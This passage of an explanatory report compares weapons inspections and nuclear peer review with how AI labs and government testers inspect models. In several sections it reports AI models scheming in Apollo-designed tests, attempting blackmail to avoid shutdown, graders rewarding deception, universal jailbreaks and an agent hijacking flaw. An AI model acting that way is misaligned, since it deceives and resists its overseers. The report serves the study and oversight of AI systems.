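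Sudan is the current test case for challenge inspections. The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* urged countries to support a challenge inspection. Sudan denies the accusation, and a national committee it set up inspected some locations and reported no evidence. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes the American ambassador's response that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute for treaty compliance and independent verification."

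The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reports that the OPCW said in September 2026 several countries had formally asked Sudan to clarify the allegations. Such a request is a milder step under the same article of the treaty. At the end of November, allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) still described calls for an investigation but no inspection.

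The OPCW's secretariat has no power to start an investigation (OPCW, 2025), so a government has to make the accusation. That government takes a diplomatic risk, and if the inspectors find nothing, the country it accused gets a clean report. AI inspections that required a formal accusation from a rival lab would probably go unused for the same reason. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September avoid this problem because they are already inside the company when a concern arises.

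An unused procedure is also hard to keep ready. The OPCW complained that, by the end of May 2025, 51 countries had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced inspectors. In November 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire some of them.

### Nuclear inspections and the Additional Protocol

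Nuclear inspectors have used managed access in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s it mostly inspected sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. It gives inspectors complementary access, which means they can visit more places, such as research centres, equipment factories and the other buildings on a nuclear site.

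The agency must give 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If its inspectors are already on the site for another inspection, it can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how hard governments bargained over these notice periods. The agency's first drafts required no notice for inspectors already on the site. Japan and Belgium wanted 24 hours everywhere, and Egypt and Syria wanted 48. The agency replied that an inspector in a control room should not have to wait a day to see what was behind a door, though a building not used daily might take time to open. A maximum of two hours had worked in field trials.

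Governments also argued over future inspection methods. Several wanted a veto over any new technique because they could not tell what it would reveal. Under the compromise, the agency's Board of Governors has to agree to a new technique in general, and the agency has to consult the country concerned, but at most locations the country has no veto. AI companies and their inspectors will have this argument too, and more often, since a new way to read a model's activations may expose information that nobody considered when they signed the contract.

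A country can ask for managed access under the protocol to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security rules, or to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. But the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a country can't provide access to certain locations, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

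Uranium enrichment plants show how managed access can work when the evidence inspectors need is close to the secret being protected. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator connects its centrifuges differently. Inspectors therefore need to see the centrifuge halls, although the design of the machines is both commercially valuable and dangerous. In 1983, after several years of talks with the IAEA, the countries that had this technology agreed to a limited number of short-notice visits to the halls each year. Inspectors can look at the pipework and take measurements, but they do not see inside the machines. The method depends on the fact that the pipes on the outside show what the plant is doing.

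The IAEA must itself "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets", according to the protocol reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). It must maintain rules for handling confidential information, include secrecy in its staff's terms of employment and have a procedure for breaches, and its Board reviews all three. A country may reject a proposed inspector and may send escorts, as long as the escorts do not delay the work. In the United States, the government must also give the owner or operator of a private site written notice before the visit, according to the statute published by Counsel Stack.

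### Whether the right to cover becomes a right to hide

Critics of managed access object that a host with something to hide will call it a secret. Defenders reply that a refusal goes on record and that the host must then settle the question in some other way. Practice inspections provide little evidence for either side. Governments held trial inspections at their own plants and bases while they negotiated the chemical treaty. These trials helped establish what a host could safely cover, but a government that inspects itself has no reason to cheat. The OPCW's current exercises, such as one in Slovakia in May 2025 where 13 inspectors practised sampling around live chemical agents, mainly test the inspectors' skills.

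Two disputes with Iran are better evidence. In early 2003 the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran at first let inspectors see only part of the workshop, and in June it refused to let them take samples. The agency reported the refusal to its Board, which called on Iran to allow sampling. When inspectors returned in August, they found that Iran had substantially rebuilt the workshop, but the samples they took still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted that autumn that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material. Iran had hidden what it could for months, but it failed because its refusal led to pressure and because uranium dust is very hard to remove.

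The second dispute went less well for the inspectors. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran refused access for more than three years, while satellite images showed extensive construction work. In September 2015 the two sides agreed on an alternative in which Iranian staff wiped surfaces for samples while the agency monitored the process. The laboratory found two uranium particles that might have been man-made, too few to support a conclusion. The agency concluded that the construction had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Iran's refusal was on record throughout, and Iran did eventually offer another way to answer the question, but by then the inspectors had largely lost the chance to answer it.

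So the reply to the objection holds only if someone can put pressure on the host quickly and the evidence lasts until they do.

Inspections have also been used for spying. The United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied on experts whom governments lent to it and continued to pay. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the disclosure contributed to the commission's end. The commission that replaced it employed inspectors directly. An AI company could reasonably ask an inspection body to do the same, and refuse evaluators who are still paid by a rival or an intelligence agency.

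### Auditing firms that hold classified work

When a government inspects a private firm that does classified work, it doesn't need managed access, because the government already owns the secrets. Under US rules, such a firm needs a facility clearance, for which officials examine its owners, its senior managers and any foreign influence over it. To see classified information, an employee then needs a personal clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know means that whoever holds a document must decide that the employee requires that particular document for her job.

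The firm keeps classified papers in approved safes or controlled rooms, and escorts visitors who have no clearance. It appoints a security officer, runs a programme to detect insiders who might leak, inspects itself every year, and reports losses and suspicious approaches to the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, oversees most of these firms. During a security review, its staff interview employees, examine records and rooms, and check whether people follow the firm's procedures. They usually announce a review but may arrive without notice. At the end they rate the firm on a scale from superior to unsatisfactory.

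A firm that does badly in a review can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it, so it has strong reasons to fix what the reviewers find. The reviewers also have clearances and face prison if they pass on what they see. Leaks are still possible. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took a vast number of documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Vetting him did not help much once he could copy files in bulk.

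An AI company's training methods belong to the company, so an outside inspector can't claim a right to all of them the way a defence reviewer can. The contractor rules fit information about hazardous capabilities better, because a government can decide who may read a weapons-related transcript and can prosecute anyone who leaks it. This is one reason some tests of AI models are classified.

### When the secret is a file or an idea

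Managed access works best for secrets that are irrelevant to the inspector's question. An AI company has many of these, including customers' data, product plans and techniques that make its models cheaper to run. It could withhold this information during an inspection, much as a navy covers a radar. The training recipe is different because it is part of the evidence. The centrifuge halls offer a partial model, if inspectors can find a feature outside the recipe that, like the pipework, reliably shows what the recipe does. Nobody has yet shown that AI training has such a feature.

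Guarding a site's perimeter also would not stop a company from moving files to another data centre, and the company could delete them in seconds without leaving physical residue for inspectors to sample. A five-day delay, which a chemical plant can obtain, would defeat an inspection of training logs. The company would therefore need to keep tamper-evident records from the start of training, and someone else should hold a copy of the index, so that inspectors could give generous notice.

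Random selection suits files better than rooms. Suppose a company has a million records of a model's attempts at tasks during training, and in 300 of them the grader rewarded deception. A random sample of 1% has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300, and the company keeps the other 99% private. The company has to fix the full list before the inspector draws the sample, or it could leave out the records that show deception being rewarded. The inspector also has to recognise deception among 10,000 records, which is harder than recognising that a shell contains nerve gas.

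The duty to offer an alternative would transfer most easily, since it needs only a contract clause. Suppose an inspector asks to read the code of a grader, which scores a model's attempts, and the company refuses because the code would show a rival how it trains its best programming model. If the company has only a right to redact, it can cut what she publishes but doesn't have to answer her question. Under a managed-access clause, it would have to propose another way to answer it. It could show her the code with the numbers blanked out, or run examples she wrote through the grader while she watched. If she still couldn't tell whether the grader rewarded deception, her report would list the question as open and describe what the company had offered. A deadline would matter as much as the duty, given how the three-year delay at Parchin undermined verification there.

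A company can protect an idea only by limiting how many people learn it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by letting only individual inspectors into some rooms, and defence firms do it by sharing information only with people who need it for their work. At an AI company, one inspector could read the training recipe and answer her colleagues' questions about it, while they worked from logs and interviews. But rival labs would then know which inspector to hire when her cooling-off period ended.

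## Inspectors from rival companies

Nuclear power companies have inspected one another for more than forty years. The visiting teams include people who run reactors elsewhere, and they take what they learn back to their own plants. AI companies have publicly tried something similar only once, in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### Why reactor operators let each other in

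In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there made the same mistake but caught it in time, and no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island.

A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and that the nuclear power industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence." *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the power companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO reviews plants and warns all of them when a fault at one could recur at others. It has no legal authority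 over its members, and regulation remained the job of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

The companies also had a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other American reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were each other's insurers. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies took the unusual step of overseeing INPO themselves while giving it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on any member.

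Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet secrecy had kept the plant's staff from learning much about a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad. The disaster led operators from both sides of the Iron Curtain to set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its peer reviews began in 1991 and drew on the experience of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Bewas' *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*.

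### How a peer review works

INPO typically sends 15 to 20 people to a plant for about two weeks. Its permanent staff lead the team, and other operators lend the other members. The team reads the plant's records in advance, then spends its time on site watching crews in the control room and the training simulator, following maintenance jobs and interviewing staff. It judges the plant against INPO's own objectives, which are stricter than the NRC's rules. In 1991 INPO reviewed each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO, and the interval is now closer to two years. WANO runs similar reviews with teams from several countries.

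The reviewers discuss their observations with the plant's staff as they go, which can reveal a misunderstanding before anyone writes it down. They then present their conclusions to the company's senior executives. The written report lists strengths and weaknesses, and the company replies with a plan to fix the weaknesses. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

None of this goes to the public. In 1991 INPO gave its evaluation reports to member companies and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the power companies sponsor, but not to the industry's liability insurers. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read the reports, but could not keep or copy them, or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

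INPO told GAO that publication would make people at the plants less candid. It also expected companies to become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements, because a public list of shortcomings against a standard of excellence would embarrass even a good plant.

INPO's president presents the ratings to the heads of the member companies at a private annual meeting, so chief executives do see how they compare. They know that they would share the cost of an accident at the worst plant. NEIL takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said "CEO involvement is the key to the success of INPO," according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

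This pressure from fellow executives can be slow to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Only then did INPO's pressure help to remove the company's two top executives, who left soon after it sent the owner a scathing assessment in early 1988.

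### Whether the reviews made reactors safer

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, according to Claims Journal. By 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. Running time measures reliability, but many of the faults and errors that shut a reactor down are also safety problems. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and from the late 1990s many plants went to companies that ran several reactors and earned more for every extra hour of operation. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no unreviewed plants to compare with.

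The NRC's behaviour is some evidence that the reviews were good. NRC staff who went along on INPO evaluations in the early 1980s found them more comprehensive than the agency's similar inspections of plant management. The NRC then cut its management inspections from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year.

But such reviews can miss serious faults. The NRC examined the management of Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984, and the following year a series of equipment failures and operator errors cut off the supply of cooling water to the plant's steam generators. The agency then started inspecting hardware as well. In 2002 workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO's teams mostly studied how people ran a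 plant and paid little attention to its design, including whether it could withstand a large tsunami. WANO later widened its reviews and made them more frequent.

The same problem could arise at an AI company if reviewers looked only at its safety procedures, because they might find every procedure in order while the training was going wrong.

Critics also object that secrecy protects bad operators, because people who live near a plant can't find out its rating. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO has already warned the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, goes further and quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left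 it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

INPO could keep its reviewers' opinions private, but a company could not lawfully use a peer review to conceal a reportable event. Plants had to report significant events to the NRC, which published the reports, and NRC inspectors checked that INPO's serious findings had reached the agency.

### Operators that hardly competed

In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own territory. A manager from Georgia who learned how an Ohio plant refuelled faster could copy the method without taking any of its customers. Many states later opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition, and INPO survived, so peer review can evidently work despite some rivalry. But the operators sell the same electricity, and other companies design most of the reactors. Knowing how to run a plant well makes it cheaper and safer but doesn't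 give the operator a product that nobody else has.

A nuclear operator sees the knowledge that visitors take home as one of the programme's benefits, but an AI company would see it as a leak.

INPO also had a regulator behind it. The NRC inspected plants, fined them and could close them, as it did at Peach Bottom. A company that ignored INPO knew the NRC might raise the same problem and force it to respond. The AI companies' accord of September 2026 has no such regulator behind it, so a lab that rejected a rival's findings would risk little more than complaints to other executives or the press.

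### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but left out o3-pro because of a technical incompatibility, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic also did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

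The testers worked through an API, an online service that lets outside programmers send requests to a model. OpenAI (2025) says it used the public API to test the Claude models, and that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. Such safeguards include filters that check requests and answers. Without them, a tester could see whether a model itself would refuse a harmful request.

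Some of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model would make up facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers. The models could not search the web in these tests, and OpenAI notes that they do extremely well on the same questions when they can.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, using 13 situations it had designed with Apollo Research to tempt a model to do something wrong and lie about it. In one, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a powerful tool that would later have been very useful. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model and averaged the results. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored almost the same overall.

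Anthropic had an AI investigator examine each model 50 times, for about 100 turns of conversation each time. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including bioweapons development. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. In extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%.

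Both companies have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the scores are out of date, but how the two rivals treated each other is still relevant.

Neither company seems to have used the exercise to attack the other. Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. On tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, the Claude models at first appeared to do worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI could have embarrassed Anthropic by publishing the raw scores, but its researchers read a large sample of the answers and decided that most of the gap came from mistakes by their automatic grader, which more often misjudged Claude's way of refusing.

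But the tests were unintentionally biased. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming situations by looking for ones that its own smaller models failed, and it had found many of its other prompts by attacking its own models. Such tests can miss weaknesses that only a competitor's model has. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score most of the conversations, and its testing software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. An outside evaluator who works with many companies' models has less reason to build tests around one of them.

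The two companies shared very little secret information with each other. They tested models that anyone could already use, and neither showed the other its model weights, training records or internal safety reports. Some of Anthropic's tests relied on writing the first words of a model's reply, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. OpenAI's API also normally hid o3's raw reasoning. The exercise therefore tested how finished models behaved and could not show whether either company followed its own safety practices.

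Even this limited access caused some friction. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team, saying the team had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The dispute shows why the agreement has to state the purpose of access. A safety tester and a product developer can send a model the same question, and the model's owner can't tell from the question how they will use the answer.

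Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, proposed a much larger version in September 2026. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. That would expose more than the 2025 exercise did, because a competitor who tests an unreleased model learns what it can do and roughly when it will come out, and could rush out its own product first.

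### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have more experience warning each other about dangers than inspecting each other. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

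According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement lets members share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break in or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

The main confidentiality term governs how members may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. Most are limited to safety and security. A member may even train a model on data made with the help of shared information, as long as the training fixes a known safety gap.

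These terms work well for a jailbreak, because the receiving company can check its own model for the same flaw and fix it, and gains little else. They are harder to apply to a capability of concern, because a company that learns that a competitor's model can suddenly do advanced biology also learns that the competitor has made progress. The full text of the agreement is not public, and a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the members enforce it.

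In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their defences, but it gave no numbers. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says it planned to try sharing with AI companies that are not members. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were also using the Forum to exchange methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that cites Bloomberg. The three companies had a commercial reason to cooperate on this, since they all lose if someone else copies their models.

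The Frontier Model Forum, like INPO, fears disclosure. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that companies will share less if they risk a penalty or a competitive disadvantage, and that joining a sharing scheme should not by itself create a duty to report to the government. That is reasonable for minor problems and near misses, but the nuclear arrangement made sure that serious safety findings still reached the regulator. An AI scheme without this safeguard would be more secretive than INPO.

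Sharing of this kind also cannot replace an inspection, because each company decides what to tell the others and nobody looks for what it has left out.

### The planned standards body

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to discuss an organisation that would go further. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the talks started before Amodei's essay of 12 September. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces them to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a competitor, reportedly advised President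 Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September they planned to set up a standards body without the government and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The September plan did not settle what the body could do to a company that broke its rules, and no confidentiality terms had emerged.

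The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most American brokers have to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. It publishes its disciplinary decisions and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A voluntary AI body without government oversight would be closer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but without a government regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back it up.

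FINRA has a better answer to the problem of inspectors remembering what they saw. Its examiners work for FINRA and do not return to a competing broker when an examination ends. If the AI body also hired its own staff, or left inspections to certified auditors, the companies would not have to let each other's employees in. The body would still collect incident reports from companies whose rivals helped to run it. It would have to keep those reports from board members who work for a lab, for the same reasons that merging companies use clean teams.

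### When a rival is the better inspector

The biggest advantage of using a rival as an inspector is its expertise, and the inspected company reveals least when the rival can already see most of the evidence. Anyone could buy access to the models in the 2025 exercise, so OpenAI and Anthropic revealed little by relaxing a few filters, and each got a set of tests that its own staff had not written.

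Rivals can also be good recipients of some hazardous information. A lab that learns of a new jailbreak probably has a model with a similar weakness, so it has a reason to fix the problem and the skill to do it. It also already protects dangerous material of its own. A small independent evaluator has no model to fix and may have weaker security.

Mutual inspections can discourage two labs from misusing what they learn, because each has to expect the other to retaliate in kind. This works only if they have about as much to lose. Suppose one lab is six months ahead. Its training records could save the other lab half a year, while the other lab's records would mostly describe methods the leader has already abandoned. The lagging lab would gain from breaking the agreement even if the leader retaliated. The leader would probably refuse to sign, though its models may be the ones that most need an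 inspection.

The nuclear operators were also equally exposed to accidents, because one at any plant could have ruined them all. AI companies are only partly in this position. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller scandal might just send that company's customers to a competitor. A competitor that expected to gain those customers would have a motive to exaggerate what it found during an inspection.

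Collusion is the opposite danger. A lab that will soon be inspected itself has a reason to be lenient. INPO can spread its reviews over dozens of nuclear plants and has permanent staff to lead them, so a visiting operator rarely has to fear that the plant she criticised will review hers next. With only half a dozen AI companies, the company just criticised would often be the next reviewer. People who meet regularly to discuss their models could also gradually start coordinating release dates, which competition law may forbid.

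Inspectors from rival companies are the wrong people to read training records, because those reveal much of the training recipe. A cooling-off period can't help, because these inspectors still work for the rival. They may also interview some of the company's best researchers, whom their employer would probably like to hire. For this work, AI companies would do better to choose independent evaluators, or to let a shared body hire experienced people away from the labs for several years at a time, on the model of INPO's permanent staff.

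## Government testers and secret test questions

To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what useful help looks like. For nuclear weapons, most of the people who know this work for governments, and much of what they know is classified. A government that tests a company's model therefore has its own secret to protect. The company won't hand over its model weights, and the government won't send its questions to the company's computers because a good list would show which steps of a weapons programme experts consider hardest.

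This conflict disappears when a developer has published its weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, has been the federal government's main tester of AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the agency downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on servers it controlled, so Z.ai never saw the questions. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, CAISI had to send its questions through cloud services. An agency might accept that for a mildly sensitive question, but not for a classified one. Special hardware may one day hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. In the best-known classified test so far, the company put its model inside a secure government environment.

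### Anthropic's nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains America's nuclear weapons. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even at a private company, so Anthropic could not safely write and grade serious questions by itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic prepared the model for it through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before.

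NNSA's testers would have needed clearances to work there. Anthropic's account of the project, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, does not specify whether any of the company's employees had clearances or read the transcripts. It reports that after a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could read.

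Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Testing it raised the secrecy problem again, because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So they tested it on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

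The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, whereas hardly any real conversations are. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. A test with only about a hundred harmless prompts can't rule out an error rate that small.

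The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught some Anthropic staff who were testing the company's defences and didn't know the classifier was running.

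Anthropic did not publish what NNSA learned from the original tests, so the public knows how well the classifier did on invented prompts but not how much help the models could have given. Anthropic and NNSA wrote and graded those prompts themselves, and no outsider can repeat the exercise. Still, the list of indicators let Anthropic's engineers build a defence without learning most of the secrets on which the list was based. The company said it would share the approach with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

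### Tests by CAISI and the UK institute

Universities and companies do much of the research in biology, chemistry and computer security, so governments own less of the relevant knowledge and testers can do more of this work outside classified rooms. CAISI shares this work with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has about eight times its budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

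OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute, now called CAISI, test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, which also allow testing in classified environments, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. With the usual safeguards in place, refusals would mostly hide what the model can do.

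Testers who want to break the safeguards need different material. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists what the company gave the two institutes: several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with descriptions of the safeguards, known weaknesses, and the specific requests that its policies prohibit. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which helped them tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. This material would also be very useful to a criminal. The government testers used it to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences in response.

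In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests about computer attacks, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It never refused in ten other tasks, which had no openly malicious purpose but required it to build a working attack on a known software flaw step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so a model that confidently invented a procedure could score as badly as one that gave real help.

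The two institutes also work together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its release on 16 July 2026 and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. The timing matters because a developer can still change a model that runs only on its own servers, but can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks during the tests.

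### How testers handle dangerous findings

The simplest precaution is to keep the questions private. CAISI publishes the number and general subject of its malicious cyber requests, but not their wording. Secrecy also makes the results more accurate, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's unpublished test, they scored 42% and 61%. The wider gap on CAISI's test suggests that the public score overstated GLM-5.2's ability, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai trained the model on the public questions, because the two tests use different kinds of task.

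Testers can also report a level or a comparison instead of an answer. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. The figures show that safeguards improved but don't reveal how to defeat them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also cites UK AISI's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months.

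A comparison is less helpful to someone who needs to know how dangerous a model is, since two models with similar scores might both be harmless or both be dangerous. Levels address this because they are defined in advance by the abilities that would matter. When an AI company announces that a model has reached the level at which the company's rules require stronger biological safeguards, readers learn roughly what the company fears the model can do, without seeing the test questions.

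Testers usually report a weakness first to whoever can fix it. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and then described them publicly.

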